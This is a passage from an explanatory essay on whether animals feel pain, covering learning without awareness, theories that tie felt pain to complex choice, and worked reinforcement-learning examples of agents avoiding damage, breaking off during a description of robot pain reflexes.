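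Other studies have failed to find learning without awareness. In *Sensorimotor predictions shape reported conscious visual experience*, Skora and colleagues (2021) gave each participant 120 trials with visible cues and 120 with hidden ones. They found strong evidence that people did not learn which action went with which hidden cue, so they left those trials out of their main analysis. Attention might explain some of the disagreement between studies. Researchers also disagree about how to tell whether somebody is unaware, which might explain some of it too.

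*Unconscious learning of likes and dislikes is persistent, resilient, and reconsolidates* distinguishes subjective from objective tests of awareness. A subjective test asks people what they saw. An objective test makes them choose between alternatives, and counts them as unaware only if they do no better than chance. People who say they saw nothing may still guess correctly well above chance, so a subjective test can classify faintly aware people as unaware. An objective test may require a picture so weak that nobody could learn much from it, aware or not. Neither the successful nor the failed attempts to show unconscious learning should therefore be treated as decisive.

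These experiments manipulate awareness of the cue, but the participants still know what the button is for and care about the money. Mason and Lavery mention an experiment closer to pain, in which people controlled the temperature of a surface touching their hand and tried to keep it steady. Without telling them, the experimenters used potentially painful rises in temperature to train them to do something else, such as tolerate increasing heat. People learned even when they couldn't report what was reinforcing their behaviour. But they presumably felt the heat all along, so although the result shows that people can learn from painful heat without realising they are learning, it doesn't show that they can learn from heat they don't feel.

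A better test would make the punishment itself imperceptible. Mason and Lavery propose giving people a lever, a button and a switch with almost no instructions. One would produce a reward and another a punishment, both too faint to notice, and the third would do nothing. It is not known whether people would come to prefer the control that gives the reward, but if they did, they would have learned a new action from outcomes they did not consciously feel.

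### What might still indicate feeling?

Mason and Lavery think four kinds of ability remain promising as signs of sentience. One is operant learning, especially when the animal pursues a goal flexibly, for example by using its mouth when it cannot use a limb. Ginsburg and Jablonka, whose theory ties consciousness to open-ended learning, suggest testing more specifically whether an animal will learn a new action to get or avoid a cue that merely predicts a reward or punishment. An experimenter might check whether this ability requires sentience by using a spinal cord cut off from the brain, repeatedly pairing a light touch with a shock and then seeing whether the cord learns to keep the leg away from the touch alone. If it did, the ability would not be a reliable sign of sentience.

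Working memory is another candidate. People with blindsight can reach around an obstacle that they say they can't see, but not if they have to wait two seconds after it appears. Patients who cannot consciously feel touch show a similar deficit. But most working memory tasks use neutral sights or sounds, so an animal that passed one might be conscious of what it saw or heard and still be unable to feel pain.

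Researchers could also ask animals to report how they feel. Experimenters have trained rats to press one lever when drugged and another when not. Rats with arthritis were better at detecting aspirin than rats without it. Rats trained to signal an alcohol hangover pressed the same lever after morphine withdrawal or an eight-hour time shift. These rats seem to be reporting that they feel unwell, but they might be using their bodily state as a signal without feeling it, since even a decerebrate pigeon can use a light as a signal. To test for awareness, Mason and Lavery would require more than 90% correct responses, because unaware subjects reach 60 or 70% at best, and would let the animal decline to answer when unsure.

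The remaining candidates are self-recognition and memory of particular events. Fish called cleaner wrasse seem to recognise themselves in mirrors, which Mason and Lavery take as strong evidence of conscious sight and awareness of the body's movements. This isn't evidence of pain. They suggest a version of the mirror test in which one mark on the fish's head, visible only in the mirror, is always uncomfortable and another is harmless. If the fish later saw both marks on its tail, where neither caused discomfort, and reacted only to the one that had been uncomfortable, it would have connected its own appearance with how it had felt.

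### Are the subjects really without feeling?

All of this depends on the assumption that the four groups lack feeling, which is most contentious for the decerebrates. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argues that the cerebral cortex isn't necessary for consciousness. He thinks the upper brainstem, including the midbrain, combines information about an animal's surroundings, its body's needs and its possible actions, and that this is enough for a basic form of experience. Part of his evidence comes from children born with almost no cortex, some of whom smile, cry and respond to familiar people. A sceptic will reply that the children might smile and cry without feeling, as the decerebrate rat supposedly cries without feeling, but Merker can ask how anyone knows this about the rat.

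Behavioural evidence alone is unlikely to resolve this question, and neuroscience hasn't resolved it yet. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) acknowledge in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* that researchers cannot yet confidently separate the contributions of the brainstem, thalamus and cortex to consciousness.

Merker's view undermines some of the decerebrate evidence more than the rest, because surgeons cut at different levels. A decerebrate rat may keep much of its midbrain, so he could argue that it feels the shock when it turns uphill. The cats that learned which of two tones predicted a shock had no midbrain, so if experience requires the structures Merker describes, they had probably lost it. His view matters more for the rats in the water tank. If feeling requires a cortex, the decorticate rats learned to climb onto the platform without feeling anything. On Merker's view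 they may have felt a good deal, and the failure of the decerebrate rats fits the idea that operant learning requires feeling. That failure fits equally well with the idea that operant learning requires some brain structure unrelated to feeling.

People with a completely severed spinal cord report feeling nothing when their foot is shocked, but these reports come from the brain, which has lost contact with the foot. They can't rule out an experience in the cord itself. Few people take this possibility seriously, and anyone who did would have to credit a small adjustment to a reflex with feeling. Still, the claim that the cord learns without awareness rests on a judgement about which systems could plausibly be conscious, not on an experimental result.

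Reports from healthy people have similar limits. Someone who denies having seen a picture may have forgotten it, or seen it too faintly to be willing to say so. Mason and Lavery concede that learning during sleep or anaesthesia shows only that the learning doesn't require being conscious at the time, since it might still depend on brain mechanisms found only in creatures that can be conscious.

These doubts are not enough to defend the claim that all learned avoidance requires feeling. Its defenders would also have to show that severed spinal cords and cats without a midbrain can feel, or that none of them really learned. But the doubts do limit the method, because the more a decerebrate animal can do, the less safely we can presume that it feels nothing.

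### From people to other systems

Even if Skora and colleagues are right that people can't learn which action to take from cues they don't see, it wouldn't follow that every system needs awareness for this. Perhaps the human brain makes a signal available for choosing actions only through processes that also make the person aware of it. Another brain, or a machine, might be able to use the signal without awareness.

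The two-second delay doesn't show that holding on to information requires awareness, even if people need awareness to do it. People with blindsight lose track of an unseen obstacle almost at once, but a camera can store a picture of it for years, and nobody thinks the camera is aware of anything. Failures to learn from hidden cues are also hard to interpret, because hiding a cue from someone usually makes the signal in the brain weaker and shorter as well as unconscious, and any of these changes might prevent the learning.

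Human evidence of this type therefore supports biological reliance at most. If people could learn a task only when they felt its rewards and punishments, we could reasonably suspect the same of rats. The case would be weaker for fish, and weaker still for bees, whose brains evolved largely separately from ours.

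## Why might a complex environment demand felt pain?

A spinal cord can learn to hold a leg out of salt water, but it could not get a dog out of a burning barn. The dog may have several ways out and no ready-made response for choosing the right one. Farnsworth and Elwood think that pain is useful only to animals that face choices like this.

Researchers who want to know whether an animal feels pain usually study its behaviour or look for particular circuits in its nervous system. Farnsworth and Elwood instead ask what kind of evolved system would need the feeling of pain to work, and then which animals have such a system.

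1. If an animal has a preset response for every situation it meets, a fixed rule is enough to protect it. Pain would add nothing, because the rule already determines what the animal does.
2. Rich senses and many possible actions create more situations than fixed rules can cover.
3. The animal then has to predict what each available action would lead to, and evaluate the results.
4. To compare results as unlike as a burn and a meal, it needs a common currency, a single scale of how good or bad things are.
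5. That currency is felt valence, and pain lies at the bad end of it.
6. So animals that choose in this way feel pain, and other animals have no use for it.

Farnsworth and Elwood call this way of choosing anticipatory behavioural autonomy. They call the choice autonomous because it depends on the animal's own evaluation, so nobody could predict it from the stimulus alone. One of their examples is land hermit crabs walking down a corridor with obstacles. The crabs turned their shells before they reached an obstacle, and turned them further if the gap was narrow. When experimenters attached plastic plates that stuck out from the shells, the crabs turned further still on their first attempt, before the plates had hit anything.

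Farnsworth and Elwood think better senses made this kind of choice worthwhile. A few light-sensitive cells can register a predator's shadow, but an eye that forms images can also reveal mates, rivals and food at a distance. Fast-moving animals with such eyes had far more information and far more ways to act on it. Farnsworth and Elwood therefore expect pain in vertebrates, octopuses, crabs and some insects and spiders. Mussels and oysters, which spend their adult lives fixed to one spot, may have little use for it.

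Most of the argument supports only a weaker conclusion. Even if pain benefits only animals that choose by evaluating outcomes, it doesn't follow that every animal that chooses this way feels pain. Similarly, fur is useful mainly to animals that produce their own heat, but birds produce their own heat and have feathers instead of fur. The stronger conclusion therefore depends heavily on the claim that the common currency is felt.

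### How fast the rules multiply

Part of the case against fixed rules is the number of situations they would have to cover. Twenty yes-or-no cues, such as whether a paw is sore, can occur in $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations, and each further cue doubles the number. An animal that met a new combination every minute, day and night, would take about two years to meet them all once, so it could hardly learn the best response to each by trial and error.

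Now suppose that the animal gives each possible action a score, and that each cue raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount. If $c_i$ is 1 when cue $i$ is present and 0 when it is absent, the score for action $a$ is

$$V_a = w_{a,1}c_1 + w_{a,2}c_2 + \dots + w_{a,20}c_{20}$$

where each $w$ is a weight. The animal does whatever has the highest score. With five possible actions, it needs 5 × 20 = 100 weights in place of a list of more than a million responses.

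Here are some invented weights for a dog with two cues and two actions.

| Action | Sore paw | Bigger dog nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Run | −4 | +6 |
| Lie down | +3 | −5 |

If the dog has a sore paw and is alone, running scores −4 and lying down scores 3, so it lies down. If a bigger dog turns up, running scores 2 and lying down scores −2, so it runs on the sore paw. The dog with the sore paw needs no separate rule for when it is both hurt and threatened.

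This saving assumes that the effects of the cues add up, which they don't always do. Imagine that smooth red berries and spiky green ones are edible, while spiky red berries and smooth green ones are poisonous. Suppose the animal gives "red" and "spiky" a weight each, adds up the weights of the cues a berry has, and eats the berry if the total exceeds some threshold. A smooth green berry has neither cue, so it scores zero, and the threshold can't be below zero or the animal would eat it. To eat both edible kinds, the animal needs each weight to exceed the threshold on its own. But then the two weights together exceed it too, so no choice of weights lets the animal eat both edible kinds and avoid both poisonous ones.

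Adding a weight for each pair of cues would solve the problem. Twenty cues make 190 pairs, so five actions would need another 950 weights, or 1,050 in all. But if every possible combination of cues could have its own effect, each action would need over a million weights, and the saving would disappear. A shared scale therefore works well in a fairly regular world, where most things are good or bad for an animal regardless of what else is going on.

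This explains why an animal would benefit from a shared scale, but it doesn't yet show that the animal feels anything. A spreadsheet could hold the hundred weights and pick the highest score. Adding up weighted cues is also a fixed rule, and evolution could supply the weights. The arithmetic is evidence against a long list of responses, but not against rules in general. Farnsworth and Elwood sometimes move from rejecting such a list to rejecting rules altogether. They describe an automatic animal as one that follows instructions of the form "if in state S do X", and treat more flexible evaluation as beyond any such procedure.

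Simple rules can also work well when nobody could calculate the best response. Brown and Birch give the example of wasps that lay their eggs in other insects and have to decide when to leave one patch of hosts to look for a better one. Some species seem to follow a rule in which the chance of leaving depends on how many hosts the wasp has met. On average, this rule comes close to the best policy where those wasps live, though it might do badly elsewhere.

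### Farnsworth and Elwood's system

To plan its way out of the barn, the dog also has to predict how each action would affect it. Engineers use forward models for a similar purpose. A forward model takes a motor command and predicts the resulting sensor readings.

Farnsworth and Elwood first describe a system with one forward model for each action. Each model predicts a single value that summarises how good or bad the result would be. A hormone could carry this value and raise or lower the threshold for performing the action. The models improve through reinforcement learning, in which good and bad results adjust later predictions.

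This system predicts outcomes and compares them on a common scale, which seems to be all the argument requires. Yet Farnsworth and Elwood say its signal could work as a distress signal but does not meet all the requirements for pain. If they are right, an animal could predict, evaluate and choose without pain, so the need for a common scale doesn't by itself show that pain is necessary.

Their fuller proposal adds a model of the animal itself. It works like this.

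1. Signals arrive from the senses, including the nociceptors, and the system compares them with the signals it expected. It uses any difference to update its expectations.
2. It then compares the updated picture with its goals, such as a comfortable temperature and an undamaged body.
3. The gaps between the two feed into the self-model, which settles into one of a huge number of possible states. Farnsworth and Elwood call this a Q-state (presumably after "qualia", the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience).
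4. The Q-state affects the release of hormones, and the hormones affect the self-model in turn. Farnsworth and Elwood think that this exchange with the body turns the Q-state into an emotion or a mood.
5. The combined state changes the thresholds for action.

In the dog with the burnt paw, strong signals from the nociceptors would create a large gap between the dog's condition and its goals. The self-model would enter a pain state and trigger the release of hormones that make the dog readier to escape or guard the paw, and less ready to do anything else. The self-model also uses memories of earlier Q-states as targets, so the dog might in effect be trying to get back to how it was before the burn.

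Hormones suit this role because they can reach the animal's whole control system and their concentrations vary by degrees. Candidates include dopamine, serotonin, cortisol in vertebrates, and hyperglycaemic hormone in crabs and their relatives. Farnsworth and Elwood present the system as one of many that evolution might have produced, but biologists could at least look for its parts.

### Cabanac: pleasure as a currency

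David McFarland and his colleagues introduced the common currency to the study of animal behaviour in the 1970s, and other biologists later interpreted it as fitness, meaning an animal's success in surviving and reproducing. But an animal can't measure its fitness before deciding whether to have another drink, so it needs some internal signal that rises and falls roughly as its fitness does.

The physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that this signal is pleasure. He argued that an animal may have to put up with thirst to relieve cold, or the reverse, and that although the two have nothing obvious in common, both can feel better or worse. If a rat feels how pleasant a drink is and how unpleasant the cold is, it can keep drinking as long as the experience as a whole is pleasant, and leave when it isn't. It then needs no separate rule for comparing thirst with cold, or either with hunger.

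Cabanac and his colleagues found that rats' choices changed smoothly as the drawbacks and rewards changed, as his theory predicts. They also drew on experiments in which some kinds of brain stimulation stayed rewarding however much an animal received, whereas food and water stop being rewarding once an animal has had enough. Such stimulation seems to act on a general reward signal without meeting any particular need. That is fairly good evidence for a shared value signal, though the signal need not be conscious.

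The philosopher Simon Brown doubts that even people have a common currency that they can feel. He suggests that pain may capture attention and make it harder to consider anything else. Brown and Birch ask whether someone deciding on a medical procedure would choose better while the problem hurt or after learning of it from a scan. Experiments support the worry. Pain makes people worse at simple tasks such as telling high tones from low ones, and people in pain tend to care too much about stopping it at once, even compared with avoiding other pain later.

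Brown and Birch suggest a reply on Cabanac's behalf. People may have an older way of deciding, in which feelings drive their choices without careful thought, and some animals may have only this one. A stronger pain would then outweigh a weaker desire. But Brown and Birch also list unconscious ways of getting the same result, such as unfelt states that suppress one another. If conflicts between motives end this way, the animal may not need a common currency.

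Animals' choices are also less orderly than a single scale would suggest. In some experiments, worms choosing between odours broke basic rules of consistent choice because detecting one odour interfered with detecting another. The experimenters stressed that all animals break the same rules in many situations. Animals may use a single scale but make errors, or use several scales and combine them only when they must.

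### Veit: pathological complexity

In *Complexity and the Evolution of Consciousness*, the philosopher Walter Veit (2022) incorporates Cabanac's idea into an account of how consciousness evolved, which he calls the pathological complexity thesis. Pathological complexity is the difficulty of the trade-offs an organism faces over its whole life as it tries to survive and reproduce. The name is misleading, since it has little to do with illness in the ordinary sense. Veit's argument has four steps.

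1. Every living thing faces such trade-offs, even a bacterium.
2. During the Cambrian explosion, more than 500 million years ago, animals evolved bodies that could do many more things, and the difficulty of choosing between them shot up.
3. Animals could choose quickly and cheaply if they valued all their options on one scale.
4. The scale that evolved was felt pleasure and displeasure, and this was the beginning of consciousness.

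In support, Veit cites the biologists Mangel and Clark, who point out that calculating the best lifetime strategy becomes impossible in practice as the number of variables increases. This is a problem for biologists trying to find that strategy, but an animal only has to do well enough to leave descendants, and the egg-laying wasps do so without the calculation.

David Spurrett raises a more serious objection, which is that an organism could learn to choose well through unconscious reinforcement learning, or could rank its options without consciousness. Even if a feeling determines the final choice, unconscious processes must first have reduced a mass of information to a simple summary, so those processes seem to account for most of the organism's success in choosing. Veit largely agrees. He accepts that evolution could have solved the problem in another way, but thinks that animals came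 to rely on feeling, which was probably an efficient solution and an easy one to evolve.

Veit adds that a ranking would not be enough. An animal that prefers drinking to sleeping also needs to know by how much, and needs a neutral point between good and bad. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether a drink was worth a walk past a predator. This is a good reason to use numbers instead of a ranking, but the numbers need not be felt, since the scores in the dog's table also have sizes and a zero point.

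Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg object that jellyfish and comb jellies can give one action priority over another, presumably without feeling anything. Veit answers that evaluation alone isn't enough for feeling, and that only a common currency strongly suggests it. He doesn't claim to know which animals have one, and allows that nematode worms may turn out to be sentient. Jablonka and Ginsburg also complain that he promises a measure of pathological complexity but doesn't provide one. Veit says he is working on one with biologists.

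A measure of complexity would make part of the thesis testable. Veit says the thesis would be threatened if some species with very complex lives couldn't make trade-offs while species with simpler lives could. But if the ability to make trade-offs did increase with complexity, this would fit unfelt evaluation just as well as felt evaluation.

Christian de Weerd similarly argues that evolutionary evidence alone gives researchers no way to separate conscious from unconscious processing. Veit, in *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2025), replies that he may use evidence from people just as a biologist studying how eyes evolved may use what is known about human eyes. That seems fair, but the human evidence that would help him most is missing. Brown and Birch say it is unclear whether anyone has investigated if people can make trade-offs just as well without consciousness.

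### Unlimited associative learning

Ginsburg and Jablonka's account of the Cambrian focuses on learning. An animal with what they call unlimited associative learning can learn about new sequences of actions and a practically unlimited number of new combinations of cues, and can build on what it has already learned. A dog might learn that smoke together with a certain whistle means danger, although neither does on its own. Later it might learn to avoid a gate because the gate has come before that combination.

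Unlimited associative learning seems to require several abilities at once. The animal must combine features into a whole, remember that whole for a while, attach a value to it and change the value when circumstances change. It must also distinguish the effects of its own movements from other events. Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that abilities like these, working together, are what even a minimal form of experience involves. If so, an animal that shows this kind of learning is very probably conscious.

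Ginsburg and Jablonka offer this learning as a marker of consciousness. An animal capable of it is probably conscious, but one that lacks it may still feel something. Veit thinks their list of abilities is too demanding because it reflects human experience. He argues that the first animals to feel anything could have felt simply good or bad, without a detailed picture of the world. Ginsburg and Jablonka respond that they drew the list from research on animals as well as people.

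An animal that only adds up separate cues will misjudge the spiky berries, which shows why an animal might need this ability but not why the ability would have to be conscious. That depends on whether the listed abilities are enough for experience, and a sceptic could accept that a creature has all of them and still ask whether it feels anything. For pain in particular, Jablonka and Ginsburg (2022), in *Pain sentience criteria and their grading*, consider flexible learning and prioritisation sufficient evidence only when combined with relevant facts about how the animal's brain is organised.

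### Is feeling worth its cost?

If feeling evolved because it was useful, its benefits should have outweighed its drawbacks, as with any other trait. In *When feeling is worth it*, Alonso and Schuck-Paim propose weighing the two. An animal may need extra nervous tissue to combine its signals and assign them value, and this tissue uses energy. The extra energy could be a small burden for an animal with a large brain but a heavy one for a tiny animal. The benefits depend on how the animal lives. An insect that dies within days, or an animal with only one way of escaping, has little opportunity to use what it might learn from pain.

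Alonso and Schuck-Paim compare a feeling animal with one that controls its behaviour well without feeling. They accept that nociception without feeling can support avoidance, adjustment to circumstances and learning from harm, so the benefit of feeling is only what it adds to these abilities. Flexible choice might be extremely valuable in a complex environment, but feeling would add no benefit if an unfeeling animal could choose just as flexibly with the same resources. Nobody has measured this added benefit, and it is hard to see how anyone could without first knowing which animals feel.

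Alonso and Schuck-Paim argue that even an animal in mortal danger doesn't need to feel extreme pain. The warning signal has to override everything else, but a mild feeling could do that if the animal's threshold for escape were low enough. Some simple animals respond vigorously to threats with no apparent feeling at all.

A reader of Alonso and Schuck-Paim's essay imagined two creatures. Dolores feels terrible pain when she is about to starve. Mildred feels much less, but still enough to make finding food her first priority. If both find food equally often, natural selection won't favour either. Alonso and Schuck-Paim accept this, provided that the extra pain brings no disadvantage. So some of the pain animals feel may serve no purpose, even if pain in general is useful.

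### Did pain come first?

Farnsworth and Elwood think that pain became useful once animals had complex choices to make. Baron, Minert and Devor (2025), in *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience*, propose almost the reverse order. Seeing a face or recognising a tune requires extensive processing in the cerebral cortex. They argue that pain does not, because its message is simply to fight or flee and is already present where incoming nerve fibres first connect in the central nervous system. They suggest that raw consciousness began with pain, and that the cortex started supplying it with more elaborate information only much later.

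Evidence about where people's brains produce pain is part of the background to this proposal. Devor (2007), in *Pain, cortex, and consciousness*, observes that painful stimuli activate parts of the cortex, but that stimulating those parts electrically doesn't cause pain. He adds that widespread epileptic activity doesn't cause pain either, and that damage to the cortex doesn't abolish it. He concludes that the experience probably arises below the cortex, though the cortex may help with learning and with planning an escape. Baron and Devor (2022) develop the idea in *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem*.

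Even if the proposal is right about where in the brain pain arises, the evolutionary order remains uncertain. Structures below the cortex have also kept evolving, so where pain arises in people today doesn't show when it first appeared. The proposal also leaves the purpose of early pain unclear. If the signal to flee is available at the first connection, a reflex could use it without any feeling.

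Animals might have felt pain first and later used it to weigh complicated choices, much as birds probably had feathers before they could fly. In that case, complexity would not have given rise to pain. Animals with complex lives would rely on pain because they had inherited it, and we could not conclude that their choices required it. Farnsworth and Elwood would also be wrong to expect no pain in animals with only simple responses.

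### Why should the evaluation be felt?

Farnsworth and Elwood accept that a finite-state automaton could predict outcomes and choose between actions, so they don't claim that prediction alone requires pain. Such an automaton has a limited number of internal states, and its present state and latest input determine what it does next. In a vending machine, for example, whether the next coin releases the chocolate depends on how many coins have already gone in, so nobody could predict the result from that coin alone. The fact that a system's behaviour can't be predicted from the stimulus alone is therefore poor evidence that the system is free.

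They draw the line at evaluation, which they say no finite automaton could carry out. One reason they give is that evaluation involves "an indeterminate number of states". But their own estimates are finite. To show that their system wouldn't need an enormous brain, they cite an artificial network of 70 nodes that learned to solve a maze and had more than 10²¹ possible states. They also estimate that a fruit fly could have 10³⁰⁰ Q-states if just 1% of its roughly 100,000 neurons contributed to them. These are about the numbers one gets by treating each unit as either on or off:

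$$2^{70} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{21}, \qquad 2^{1000} \approx 10^{301}$$

An automaton doesn't have to contain a list of all its states, which nobody could write out, just as the animal with a hundred weights doesn't have to list a million situations.

Farnsworth and Elwood might answer that the number of states isn't fixed, because animals learn and their brains change. But the number is finite at any moment, and a brain of limited size can only ever have so many distinguishable states. They could also point out that hormone levels vary continuously, so a system that uses them isn't strictly a finite automaton. But the mercury level in an old thermostat also varies continuously, and nobody thinks this makes the thermostat feel anything.

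Farnsworth and Elwood's other reason is that evaluation belongs to the whole organism and not to any of its parts. But the parts of an automaton also form a whole, which is just a larger automaton. If one part has ten states and another has twenty, the two together have up to 200. The whole can also do things that no part does alone, such as sell chocolate in the case of a vending machine. Farnsworth and Elwood also have in mind that an animal pursues its own goals, which normally serve its survival and reproduction, while a vending machine serves its owner. This difference may be important, but it concerns whose goals the evaluation serves, not whether a finite system could do the evaluating.

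Even if they were right that no automaton could evaluate its options as an animal does, they would still have to explain why a Q-state is felt. They write that it "may be interpreted as the informational embodiment of a quale", and they believe a representation of the self can produce an experience. On this view, the feeling of pain is what it is like for the whole animal to be in that state, and it is unpleasant because the state is so far from the animal's goals.

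They have reasons for preferring this view to some others. Some theories of consciousness add a part of the brain that monitors its signals, and critics object that this only moves the problem to the monitor. If the feeling is the state itself, the brain needs no such monitor. But this helps us choose between accounts of a creature we already know is conscious. It doesn't show that a creature with Q-states must be conscious. A heating controller can register that a house is ten degrees colder than it should be and turn up the boiler, but few people would think this feels unpleasant to the controller.

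Farnsworth and Elwood can reply that the controller has no model of itself. They then need to explain why modelling oneself as far from one's goals should feel like anything, and they mostly assume that it does rather than argue for it. A functionalist may supply the missing step, but it would come from a general theory of the mind. The complexity of the environment would explain only why animals evolved such states.

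## Could a planner use damage signals that nobody feels?

Farnsworth and Elwood hold that an animal with many options has to predict where each one leads and feel how good or bad the result would be. Anyone who thinks the feeling is unnecessary can try to describe a system that predicts and compares without it. An agent, meaning anything that acts, whether animal, robot or program, could do this with five parts:

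- a state, which records how things stand, including how hungry the agent is and whether it is injured
- a set of possible actions
- a model, which gives the probability of each result of each action
- a damage cost, which is a number for how much harm a result involves
- a rule for choosing, which is to take the action with the highest expected total.

The total for an action is

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[\,G(s,a,s')-D(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\,\bigr]$$

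Here $s$ is the present state, $a$ is an action and $s'$ is a state that the action might lead to. $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability, according to the model, that $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. $G$ is what the agent gains on the way, such as food, minus any effort, and $D$ is the penalty for damage. $V(s')$ is the value of $s'$, which is the highest total the agent can expect from there on. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later gains and harms count for less than immediate ones. The sign $\sum$ means that the agent works out the bracket for each possible $s'$, multiplies it by the probability of that $s'$ and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the largest $Q$.

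### The hot strip

Suppose food lies on the far side of a hot strip of floor and is worth $10h$ to an agent with hunger $h$. If the agent crosses the strip, it gets a minor burn (damage 4) with probability 0.8 or a severe one (damage 30) with probability 0.2. The expected damage is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 30 = 9.2, so crossing is worth $10h - 9.2$.

The agent could also avoid the heat by walking round the strip. The effort of walking subtracts 1 from the value of this option, and there is only a 70% chance that the food will still be there, so the detour has a value of $7h - 1$. For simplicity, we ignore everything that happens after the meal, so $V(s')$ is zero.

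| Hunger | Damage costs | Crossing | Detour | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | 0.8 | 6 | detours |
| 3 | normal | 20.8 | 20 | crosses |
| 3 | doubled by a wound | 11.6 | 20 | detours |

An uninjured agent crosses once its hunger passes about 2.7. If a wound doubles the damage penalties, the agent doesn't cross until its hunger passes 5.8.

This agent adjusts to its bodily state and weighs harm against gain, much as the hungry worms did at the fructose barrier. But unlike the worms, whose nerve cells the barrier was already stimulating, the agent responds to burns that haven't happened. Most of the expected damage comes from the severe burn, which the agent may never have suffered and would usually escape if it crossed.

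No term in the sum represents feeling, but the agent could still feel something, because an equation can leave out something that is true of the system it describes. The equations for the motion of the molecules in a gas need not include temperature, yet the gas has a temperature. A functionalist could say that an agent whose signals play these roles has feelings, whether or not anyone wrote them into the sum. The example does show that hunger, probabilities, penalties and a comparison are enough to produce this behaviour, without anyone adding feeling as a further ingredient. It doesn't show that animals choose in this way, or that a feeling would be useless to those that do.

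Evolution could set the penalties for burns without anyone feeling anything, since animals whose penalties were too small would leave fewer offspring. The penalties therefore need not come from pain, even though somebody who knows what burns feel like chose the values 4 and 30 here, and perhaps pain supplies them in animals. The agent can also derive part of the penalty from lost food. Suppose a severe burn would stop it from foraging for five days, and a day's foraging is worth 5 points. Then 25 of the 30 points are lost food, and a planner that looked further ahead would include that loss in $V(s')$, so even an agent that valued only food would have a reason to stay off the strip.

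### Learning from burns or planning around them

A system can also avoid damage without a model, by recording how its actions have turned out. For example, a learner could start with a value of 0 for both crossing and the detour, and move an action's value halfway towards each new result. Its hunger is 1, so a crossing with a minor burn scores 10 − 4 = 6 points and one with a severe burn scores 10 − 30 = −20.

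The learner happens to cross first and gets only a minor burn, so the value of crossing rises to 3. The value of the detour is still 0, so the learner crosses again, gets another minor burn, and the value of crossing rises to 4.5. The third crossing causes a severe burn, which lowers the value to −7.75, and the learner then tries the detour. A planner given the odds would have taken the detour from the start.

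The learner has some advantages, since it doesn't need to know anything about heat and can look up a stored value almost instantly. But that value is for crossing at a hunger of 1, and may be badly wrong at a hunger of 3. If the strip cools down, the learner won't find out, because it has stopped crossing. A planner that sees the heater turn off can change one entry in its model and cross at once, though if its model wrongly predicts that the strip is safe, it may cross and get burned.

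Learning gets harder when the damage comes long after the mistake. If an animal performs five actions and the last one ends in pain, it could be any of the five that was at fault. The neuroscientist Ben Seymour (2019), in *Pain*, describes how reinforcement learning deals with this. The learner doesn't wait for the outcome. At every step it checks whether its prospects have become better or worse than it had predicted:

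$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the value it predicted at time $t$, $r_t$ is the reward it receives (negative for damage) and $V(s_{t+1})$ is its prediction one step later. The difference, $\delta_t$, is the prediction error, which it uses to correct $V(s_t)$.

Suppose a corridor leads to a doorway, and past the doorway is a hot floor that does 10 points of damage. For simplicity, assume that $\gamma$ is 1 and that the learner corrects each error in full. On the first walk, the learner takes the damage just after the doorway, so the doorway's value falls from 0 to −10. On the second walk, it moves from the corridor, worth 0, to the doorway, worth −10, so the corridor's value also falls to −10. On the third walk, it gets a warning as soon as it enters the corridor, without knowing or needing to know why the corridor is bad.

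This method can't save the dog in the burning barn, because the dog has no stored value for jumping from a hayloft or running through burning straw. A planner could estimate both if its model covered falls and fire in general. For example, it might have learned from smaller jumps that higher ones do more damage. But planning takes a lot of computation. With five possible actions at every step, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible sequences of ten actions, even ignoring chance. Practical planners look a few steps ahead and use learned values to estimate what comes after. These stored values serve as the summary that Veit thinks felt pleasure and displeasure provide.

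### Pain as a control signal

Seymour thinks the human brain combines all of these methods. When a child touches a hot stove, pulling away immediately limits the burn, but Seymour argues that most of the benefit of pain comes from all the later times the child doesn't touch the stove. He therefore treats pain primarily as a signal for controlling behaviour, and only secondarily as a measurement of the injury.

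Several systems use this signal. Innate responses such as withdrawal come first, within a few hundred milliseconds. Pavlovian learning lets the sight of a glowing ring trigger some of these responses before the child touches anything. Through instrumental learning, the child stores a value for each of its actions, without needing a model of the world. Cognitive learning builds such a model, so the child can work out that a pan just off the stove will be hot, or take a parent's word for it.

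An unexpected burn sets off innate and Pavlovian responses, which are fast and fairly safe. The cognitive system can then work out what caused the burn and what to do about it. Once a response works reliably, instrumental habit takes over because it takes less effort than thinking.

This account may also explain why pain matches nociceptor activity so poorly. If the function of pain is to teach, how much it hurts should depend on how much there is to learn. Seymour predicts that a brief pain will hurt more when its cause is uncertain, when the lesson will be useful for a long time and when the person can do something about the pain. He admits that the evidence for part of this is mixed. He also offers a reason why pain may fade during an escape. The wiring for innate responses branches off early in the pain pathway, so the brain can't easily stop a wounded animal from nursing its paw without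 damping the nociceptive signal in the spinal cord, which also reduces the pain.

All of this could be true of a signal that nobody feels. Seymour asks whether the signal that drives learning is conscious pain or a separate, subconscious signal, and he doesn't give one answer for the whole brain. The systems need not share exactly the same signal. Innate responses depend on nociceptive input from the earliest parts of the pathway, before much processing can happen. He connects conscious pain with the cognitive system, on the grounds that planning, explicit reasoning and working memory are conscious processes.

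Seymour also argues that conscious pain must at least influence the planning system. Even if pain were an epiphenomenon, he writes, perceiving it would still lead people to avoid it in future. But an epiphenomenon causes nothing, so the avoidance would come from the brain activity that produced the pain. Seymour may be right that conscious pain affects how people plan, but this argument doesn't establish it.

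If he is right, people rely on feeling when they plan around injury, which is a claim of biological reliance. His model gives no reason to think every planner must, because the prediction error in the corridor has the same value whether or not anyone is conscious of it.

### Robots that withdraw and robots that learn

Engineers have put damage signals into robots for years, at first mostly to trigger reflexes. Despite its title, *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain* (Kuehn and Haddadin, 2016) sets aside the emotional experience of pain and deals only with nociceptive signals. Kuehn and Haddadin designed a simulated skin two centimetres thick, with three layers of artificial nerve cells. The deeper an object presses, the more cells fire. The system also responds to pressure, impact speed and repeated contact, and sorts the result into four classes.

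1. With no pain, the robot corrects for the disturbance and carries on.
2. With light pain, it draws back smoothly and returns when the contact is over.
3. With moderate pain, it draws back faster and further.
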